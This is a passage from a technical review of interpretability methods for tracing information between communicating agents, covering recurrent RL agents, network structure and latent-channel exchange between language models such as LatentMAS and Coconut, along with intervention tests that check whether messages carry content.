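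So attention weights can be a good guide to influence if training makes them one. This doesn't make the weights of a policy trained without the penalty a good guide, because the penalty produces a different policy. Kailas and colleagues' mathematical argument for the penalty is also weaker than their results. They argue that lower entropy increases the distance between the selected links and the rest. But by their measure, the distance is the same whether attention is spread evenly over four agents or split evenly between two, although the entropy falls from two bits to one. The distance grows only when one agent receives more than half the weight.

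Each of these policies has a single graph layer and no recurrent memory, so the explanations cover one link at one moment and can't show where the neighbour got its information.

Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025), in *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call interpretability "anecdotal" in the field. They group the open problems by whether they concern one agent, several agents or the training process. The problems for several agents are:

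- identifying teams of agents with similar roles
- measuring each agent's contribution
- monitoring communication in natural language
- decoding learned messages
- coordinating swarms

Tracing a fact from agent to agent has no separate entry. It requires both decoding messages and measuring contribution. Poupart and colleagues suggest using causal interventions for the decoding.

### How the shape of a network affects its codes

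Dubova, Moskvichev and Goldstone (2020), in *Reinforcement Communication Learning in Different Social Network Structures*, varied who could communicate with whom in groups of ten agents. In each game, a speaker sent one of four symbols to a neighbour, and both earned a reward if they chose the same action. The reward also discouraged them from repeating one action too often.

| Network | Links | Consistency of signaling and listening | Codes |
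|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Two neighbours each | High | Local dialects |
| Small-world | A ring with a few long-distance links | High | Local dialects |
| Random | Two neighbours on average | Intermediate | Shared by the group |
| Fully connected | Everyone | Lowest | Shared by the group |

Consistency here means speaker consistency, defined above, and its counterpart for listening, which relates an agent's actions to the symbols it hears. Both fell as the average number of partners per agent rose to about five. Adding long-distance links to a ring made the codes more uniform. In networks with mostly local links, even a single agent could use different codes for speaking and listening.

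Agents in the ring earned the highest reward, but Dubova and colleagues suggest that they did so by varying their actions rather than by coordinating through messages. Consistent use of symbols is therefore not enough to show that communication helps.

These agents were feed-forward networks with no recurrent memory, and each game ended after one message, so they never passed anything on. The experiment shows how the connections between agents affect the codes they learn, not how facts travel. If a fact did travel around a ring with dialects, it could be represented by a different symbol on each link, and a researcher who looked for the same symbol everywhere would lose track of it.

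### A relay with three agents

Suppose agent A sees a bit b on its board, and agent C, which can't see that board, has to choose door 1 if b is 1 and door 0 otherwise. Agent B passes the bit on:

1. A sees b.
2. A's message reaches B.
3. B waits.
4. B's message reaches C.
5. C waits.
6. C chooses a door.

By step 6 all three memories may hold b, because nothing makes A or B forget it. Probes could show when the bit arrived in each memory, but not which copy affects the choice.

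An experimenter can test this by running two episodes that differ only in b. After a chosen step, they copy one agent's whole memory from one episode into the other and check whether C changes its door.

| Memory replaced | After step 1 | After step 2 | After step 3 | After step 4 | After step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | changes | same | same | same | same |
| B | same | changes | changes | same | same |
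| C | same | same | same | changes | changes |

The cells marked "changes" trace the path of the bit b. Before b reaches an agent, the agent's memory is identical in both episodes, so copying it from one to the other has no effect. After the agent has passed b on, changing its copy no longer affects C unless the agent sends b again.

If C can also hear A directly, there are two possible routes, and blanking messages can separate them:

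| Message blanked | C relies on B | C relies on A | C can use either |
|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | guesses | correct | correct |
| B to C | guesses | correct | correct |
| A to C | correct | guesses | correct |
| A to C and B to C | guesses | guesses | guesses |

The last column shows the duplicate version of the doors task, in which two routes carry the same bit. No single cut has any effect there, so testing one link at a time would suggest that messages don't matter. In a broadcasting design such as CommNet, we also have to change A's message for one receiver but not the other, by replacing A's term in that receiver's average.

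Another test checks whether b affects C only through B's message. The experimenter changes b on A's board but gives C the message B would have sent with the old b. If C's choice still changes, b affects C by another route, such as a direct message from A or a movement of A's that C can see.

B may also combine b with an independent bit of its own, d. If the right door is b XOR d and B sends only that answer, a probe for b would fail on the message, as in the combining version of the doors task, yet flipping b would change C's door every time. Interventions can therefore trace b's influence through a step like this even when a probe can't decode b from the message.

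The number of routes a fact can take through the network grows quickly. If five agents all broadcast at every step, a fact can stay with its current agent or move to any of the other four at each step. Over ten steps, there are 5^9, or about two million, routes from one given agent to another. Testing individual messages and memory updates is much easier, since there are only 200 messages and 50 updates. Where several routes carry the same fact, researchers also have to test combinations.

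### What researchers have traced so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have traced a fact across two or more links between recurrent agents trained by reinforcement learning. Some of the necessary tests exist for a single link, and others for relays of language models.

*Shared Spatial Memory Through Predictive Coding* (Fang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to tracing influence through a network of recurrent agents. Its agents search mazes for a hidden target and exchange short messages, and each uses an LSTM to track its own movement. When the researchers disabled 20 units sensitive to the distance between agents, the network's predictions of that distance were worse than after disabling random units. Disabling LSTM units that respond to a partner's location also impaired predictions of position. The network's predictions therefore depend on these units, but the researchers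 did not measure whether disabling them changed how the agents moved.

Fang and colleagues also replaced a true message with one previously paired with a false target, and the receiver headed for the false target. The message therefore affected the receiver's movement, but the researchers did not trace where the sender's information had come from or follow that information to a third agent.

*What You Can't See Is What You Learn* (Marincat, 2026) is the nearest match to the relay example. It uses four copies of a small language model in a fixed chain. The first copy reads a starting number from 0 to 16, and the others each apply an operation to it or pass it on. Each copy sees only its own part of the problem and sends the next one two vectors. When Marincat cut the messages, performance fell to chance in all ten of these chains.

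In six of the chains, Marincat then replaced messages with ones from other episodes. Later behaviour stayed the same in 94 to 100 per cent of cases at every link tested when the replacement stood for the same intermediate number as the original. When it stood for a different number, the final answer shifted towards the answer that number would give. These tests show which route the information takes and that the messages along it carry the intermediate number.

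One chain whose copies could all read the whole problem also learned to solve new problems, and it also needed its messages. But its messages did not work when transplanted into other episodes, even when they stood for the same number. A failed transplant therefore doesn't show that a link is unused, because a message's meaning may depend on the rest of the episode.

Each copy in Marincat's chains acts only once, so those experiments don't test how long an agent holds a fact before passing it on. Timing matters in the experiment in *Hidden Messages Between Diffusion Language Model Agents* (Gazzaev, Muravyov and colleagues, 2026), where models write an answer by revising it repeatedly and can exchange vectors between revisions. One agent is told which of ten slots it needs, and the other has the table of codes, so the first must send a request and the second must send back the code.

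With both transfers, the first agent was always right. With a single exchange just before the answer, it was right only 10.8 per cent of the time, about the same as with no messages, because the request reached the second agent too late for it to look up the code. When the researchers changed the entry in the table, the first agent gave the new code every time. Its answer therefore depended on both a table it had never seen and its own earlier request to the second agent.

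## When language models exchange internal states

The language models that Marincat and Gazzaev and colleagues studied pass each other vectors instead of words. Ordinarily, a language model writes readable text one word or part of a word at a time, and its later steps and other models work from that text. Some newer systems skip the text and either feed a model's hidden state back to it as its next input or pass hidden states from one model to another. We can't read such a memory or message, so, as with the receiver at the doors, we have to ask what the vectors hold and whether changing them changes the answer.

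### Feeding a hidden state back

A language model turns each word of its input into a vector, called an embedding, and passes it through a stack of layers. From the last layer's hidden state, it calculates a probability for every possible next word. It picks a word, and that word's embedding becomes the next input. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced a method called Coconut that skips the choice of a word:

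```
ordinary step:  next input = embedding of the word chosen from h_t
latent step:    next input = h_t
```

Hao and colleagues call a hidden state used in this way a continuous thought. A choice among 150,000 words carries at most about 17 bits, while a hidden state consists of hundreds or thousands of numbers. A thought could therefore hold several candidate next steps at once, and they argue that their model did this to keep several branches of a logic puzzle open. After a set number of thoughts, the model goes back to writing words.

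Training starts from examples with written reasoning. At each stage, thoughts replace one more written step, beginning with the earliest. The loss covers only the remaining words, so a thought doesn't have to encode the step it replaced.

Feeding the state back makes a transformer language model recurrent, but unlike an LSTM, it can also attend to every earlier position, including the question. If the question contains everything the model needs, the thoughts are like the message in the duplicate version of the doors task, and the model can answer correctly without them.

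### Passing a cache to another model

At each layer, a transformer computes a key and a value for every position in its input. Later positions compare their queries with these keys and take a weighted average of the values, much as a TarMAC agent compares its query with its peers' signatures. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache to avoid recomputing them.

Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, use the cache as a message. Their system, LatentMAS, needs no training. In its sequential form, four agents act as planner, critic, refiner and solver:

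1. The planner reads the question and its instructions.
2. It generates a series of continuous thoughts. A fixed matrix adjusts each hidden state so that it resembles a word embedding before the model takes it as input.
3. The system copies the planner's keys and values from every layer, covering both the question and the thoughts.
4. It places them in front of the critic's own keys and values at the matching layers, so the critic can attend to them as if it had processed those positions itself.
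5. The critic and the refiner generate thoughts and pass on their caches in the same way. Only the solver writes text.

Zou and colleagues prove that a receiver computes the same outputs from the cache as from the sender's outputs directly, and call the transfer lossless. The proof covers what reaches the receiver but not what the receiver uses, so it would also hold for a receiver that ignored its predecessors entirely.

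Other systems differ in what they send, which layers they connect and how the receiver takes it in. *Beyond tokens* (2026), a survey, classifies them by these three differences. Cache-to-Cache, for example, also sends the cache from every layer, but a trained network blends it with the receiver's own cache.

### Splitting an effect into parts

Zhang and Emu (July 2026) tested LatentMAS in *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* by replacing the message just before it entered the receiver. They compared four settings: no message, the sender's message about another problem, a message the receiver generated for itself with the same amount of computation, and the sender's message about the current problem. They also defined five measures, three of which adapt positive signaling, positive listening and CIC to continuous messages.

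| Measure | What it compares |
|---|---|
| Positive signaling | The current message with whether the sender's own answer is correct |
| Positive listening | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with none |
| CIC | The receiver's predictions with the current message and with one from another problem |
| Content-attributable gain (CAG) | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with one from another problem |
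| Self-substitution gap (SSG) | Accuracy with the current message minus accuracy with a self-generated one |

The differences in accuracy add up exactly:

```
current - none = (other problem - none) + CAG
CAG            = (self-generated - other problem) + SSG
```

In the duplicate version of the doors task, a receiver might read the answer from its board but have learned to wait for a message before it opens a door. Any message prompts it to act, so a message from another episode helps as much as one from the current episode, and CAG is zero. In the combining version, a receiver that uses both bits has to guess if it gets no message, and it does no better with a message from a random other episode, so its whole gain of 50 percentage points is CAG.

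Zhang and Emu tested versions of the language model Qwen3 with 4 and 8 billion parameters on GSM8K (school arithmetic), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MATH-500 (competition mathematics). For the other-problem setting, they averaged the results of four messages. The effects are in percentage points.

| Task and model | Problems × runs | Overall effect | Effect of another problem's message | CAG |
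|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 4B | 100 × 3 | −1.00 | −6.17 | +5.17 |
| GSM8K, 8B | 60 × 2 | +1.67 | +3.96 | −2.29 |
| ARC-Challenge, 4B | 80 × 2 | −0.63 | −2.97 | +2.34 |
| ARC-Challenge, 8B | 40 × 2 | 0.00 | −1.56 | +1.56 |
| MATH-500, 4B | 60 × 1 | +15.00 | +8.33 | +6.67 |
| MATH-500, 8B | 40 × 1 | +10.00 | +8.13 | +1.88 |

For the 4B model on GSM8K, the 95 per cent intervals of both parts exclude zero. The overall effect is near zero because a message about the wrong problem does harm and the right content makes up for most of it. A positive CAG doesn't mean that the message is worth sending, since this receiver did slightly better with no message. Both signs reverse in the 8B model, but Zhang and Emu do not say that those intervals exclude zero, so the reversal may be due to chance.

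The 4B model gained 15 points on MATH-500, and more than half of that gain remained when the message was about a different problem. The other 6.67 points (interval 0.42 to 12.50) equal a net gain of four problems out of 60. For the 8B model, the interval for CAG includes zero.

The self-substitution gap tests whether the useful content had to come from another agent. For the 4B model on GSM8K, the gap was −2.00 with an interval that includes zero, so there is no sign that the sender's message was better than one the receiver could have made. For the 8B model on MATH-500, it was +10.00, with an interval from 2.50 to 20.00. This equals the overall effect, so the receiver's own message about the right problem was no better than no message, even though a sender's message about the wrong problem added 8.13 points. We shouldn't conclude much from such an odd pattern in a single run of 40 problems,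 where 10 points is a net difference of four answers.

The samples are also too small to show that any of the effects on GSM8K and MATH-500 is negligible, since every CAG and SSG interval that Zhang and Emu plot for these benchmarks extends more than one point from zero. Changes in the receiver's first predicted word were a poor guide to accuracy. Messages improved results on MATH-500 even in runs where they hardly changed that word, so a first-word measure can miss later influence, as one-step CIC does.

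### When the receiver needs the message

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested LatentMAS on larger samples, with 500 problems in each of five runs. On GSM8K, the 4B model scored 1.52 points higher with the right cache than with a mismatched one (90 per cent interval 1.08 to 1.96), while the difference for the 8B model was 0.00 (−0.98 to +0.98). These results support a small effect of content at 4B but not a reversal at 8B. In all seven combinations of task and Qwen3 model tested, the difference was reliably below 2.8 points, a limit they chose because it is the average gain Zou and colleagues report over agents that exchange text. They did not test MATH-500, where Zhang and Emu measured the largest effects.

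Cheng and colleagues then tested the same untrained relay, which had made almost no difference on GSM8K, by giving the sender a fact that the receiver lacked. The sender saw a list of four made-up names, each with a made-up code word, and the receiver had to say which name went with a given code word. With the right cache, the 8B model answered all 1,500 questions correctly. With a cache made from an irrelevant list, it got 23 to 25 per cent right, which is about chance. With the cache from another question, it got only 11 per cent right, because about 64 per cent of its answers matched the other list.

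However, a channel can fail to deliver a fact that the receiver needs. On the same kind of question, receivers using Cache-to-Cache answered 23.0 per cent correctly when given the right cache and 22.7 per cent when given a mismatched one. With KVComm, which sends only some of the layers, the figures were 31.6 and 22.6 per cent.

Gazzaev and colleagues (October 2026) also split the facts between agents. Their agents are diffusion language models, which revise an answer repeatedly, and each message between them consists of four vectors of 128 numbers. In one task, the agents must follow a chain of two to four lookups. In another, they answer a science question, and each agent gets one of the two facts that support the answer.

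| Task | No message | Matched message | Mismatched message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup chains | 8.6% | 72.9% | 9.3% |
| Science questions | 72.6% | 80.8% | 46.8% |

The message affects the receiver's answer through its content. On the 2,000 lookup examples, the receiver scored 63.6 points higher with the matched message than with the mismatched one (95 per cent interval, 61.5 to 65.8). When the researchers changed the sender's fact, the receiver changed its answer in 89.4 per cent of cases and gave the answer implied by the new fact in 72.9 per cent.

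In Zhang and Emu's terms, the overall effect of messages on the lookup task, compared with having no message, is 64.3 points, made up of 0.7 from any message and 63.6 from the right content. For the science questions, it is 8.2 points, made up of −25.8 from any message and +34.0 from the right content. The 34.0 figure overstates how useful the messages are. Training had encouraged them to encode an answer option, and the mismatched ones always came from a question with a different answer, so they pushed the receiver towards a wrong option.

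These effects are much cleaner than those in Zhang and Emu's audit, partly because the receiver can't find the answer alone in the lookup task but usually can on GSM8K. Gazzaev and colleagues also used larger samples and trained the channel with supervision. For the lookup task, they trained it specifically so that matched and mismatched messages would lead to different answers. The receiver's need for the message seems to matter most, because an untrained channel produced equally clear effects with Cheng and colleagues' made-up lists. The difference between the studies is therefore not evidence that diffusion models communicate better than other language models.

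### Zeros, random vectors and borrowed thoughts

In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence* (June 2026), Yang, Chen and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model, SWITCH, to start and stop latent reasoning on its own. They then tested what happened when they changed the hidden state that the model feeds back, mainly on MATH-500 problems it had solved with the help of latent steps before the change.

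| What replaced the hidden state | Accuracy | Loss in points |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100% | 0 |
| A random vector of the same length | 90.5% | 9.5 |
| The latent step left out | 81.0% | 19.0 |
| Zeros | 33.3% | 66.7 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that the answer depends on the specific hidden state and that an arbitrary non-zero vector can't replace it, but their results fit the opposite conclusion better. The model still solved nine problems in ten with a random vector, which contains nothing about the problem. Performance fell sharply with zeros, but this shows only that the model can't handle zeros, not that the original state held part of the solution.

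Even the 9.5-point loss is hard to interpret. The test includes only problems the model had solved, so a disturbance can only lower the score. On all the problems tested, accuracy was 72 per cent with random vectors and 70 per cent without the latent step, against 42 per cent with zeros. Yang and colleagues don't give the size of the selected group, but the percentages fit 21 problems, with 2, 4 and 14 lost. If so, the difference between using random vectors and leaving out the step is two problems. A better test of whether the content matters would use hidden states from a different problem.

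Kshirsagar (2026), in *The Weight of Silence*, found the same order of damage in a language model that picks chess moves after four continuous thoughts, but drew the opposite conclusion. Over 1,000 positions, 56.7 per cent of the model's moves were legal. Replacing every thought with one fixed average left 56.5 per cent legal, random vectors left 55.5, and zeros left 11.3. With zeros, only 19 per cent of the outputs had the required format, so the ablation had broken the model's ability to answer at all. The original thoughts were also nearly identical across boards, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Small differences could still carry information, so the replacement test is stronger evidence that the moves don't depend on what the thoughts contain. The model can read the board directly from the prompt.

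Random vectors can also be harmful. *CALR* (Wei, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined Render-of-Thought, a system whose latent states come from compressed images of written reasoning. Removing or randomising the states lowered its accuracy from 43 per cent to 1, but replacing them with states from another problem lowered it only to 42. Accuracy therefore depended on the model receiving vectors of a familiar kind, but hardly on which problem they came from. The table compares these results with those from LatentMAS.

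| System and task | Original | Zeros | Random | From another example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWITCH, solved maths problems | 100% | 33.3% | 90.5% | not tested |
| Chess model, legal moves | 56.7% | 11.3% | 55.5% | 56.5% (fixed average) |
| Render-of-Thought | 43% | 1% (removed) | 1% | 42% |
| LatentMAS 8B, medical questions | 75.2% | 60.5% | 0% | 74.8% |
| LatentMAS 8B, made-up lists | 100% | 1.8% | not tested | 11.1% |

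Zeros do more damage than random vectors in SWITCH and the chess model, but less in LatentMAS on medical questions. This probably depends on where the vectors enter. SWITCH and the chess model receive them as inputs, and in normal use those inputs never have length zero. LatentMAS receives them in a cache, where zero values add nothing to the average that the receiver reads, while random values add noise at every layer. Only the last column separates the effect of a message's content from the effect of its presence. If we tested LatentMAS only with zeros, we would credit the sender's messages with 14.7 points on the medical questions, but their content accounts for 0.4.

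If a replacement test swaps the original content for something uninformative and accuracy stays the same, the model can reach that accuracy without the original content. A drop in accuracy is harder to interpret, because the replacement may simply have disrupted the model. *What's Holding Back Latent Visual Reasoning?* (2026) relies on this asymmetry in its study of four systems that reason about images. In each system, at least one uninformative replacement left accuracy roughly unchanged.

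Content does matter in some models. Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, trained small Coconut models on two tasks and then removed the thoughts. Accuracy hardly changed on a puzzle about paths through a graph, from 98.0 to 97.8 per cent, but fell from 35.7 to 7.7 per cent on arithmetic. Removal doesn't show whether the model needs the thoughts' content or only their presence, so they also copied the thoughts from one question into a run on another. In the arithmetic task, this moved the output towards the first question's answer, more than copying the states from the positions of the question itself did. The arithmetic thoughts therefore carried information about a particular problem.

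### Which methods carry over

| Method for small recurrent agents | Use in language models |
|---|---|
| Replacing a message with one from another episode | Carries over and is the main test of content |
| Giving each agent a fact that the other lacks | Carries over and gives the clearest effects |
| Copying a memory between episodes | Carries over, but has to include every route, usually the whole cache |
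| Probing | Carries over, with stricter controls |
| Trying every possible message | Does not carry over, because continuous messages have no finite list |
| Counting how often messages and actions occur together | Does not carry over, because almost every message is unique |
| Reading forget gates | Does not carry over, because a standard transformer has none and its cache keeps every position |
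| Searching for fixed points or extracting a state table | Does not carry over directly, because each step also reads a cache that keeps growing |

Since researchers can't try every continuous message, Zhang and Emu's version of CIC compares the real message with a few from other problems. This avoids the zero score that the original formula gives when the sender gives one message a probability of 1. But the result depends on which substitute messages the researcher picks, as the mismatched answers in the science questions showed.

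Probe results are even easier to over-interpret here than in an LSTM, because a sender's cache represents its whole prompt. Hao and colleagues had described a branching pattern, but Aswal and colleagues also found it in models that used learned filler vectors and fed no hidden state back, so it can't be evidence for the recurrence. Wei and colleagues tested a system whose latent codes could be decoded into readable reasoning steps. Removing, randomising or swapping the codes left its accuracy between 51 and 53 per cent, compared with 53 originally, so the model was answering from the question without using those steps.

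In Cheng and colleagues' tests of LatentMAS, all the agents were copies of one model. When copies share a question, the receiver could often have computed the message itself. The self-substitution gap measures how much the receiver gains from a peer's message beyond what it could get from more computation of its own. Even if the gap is zero, the message may still change the receiver's answer, and its content may matter.
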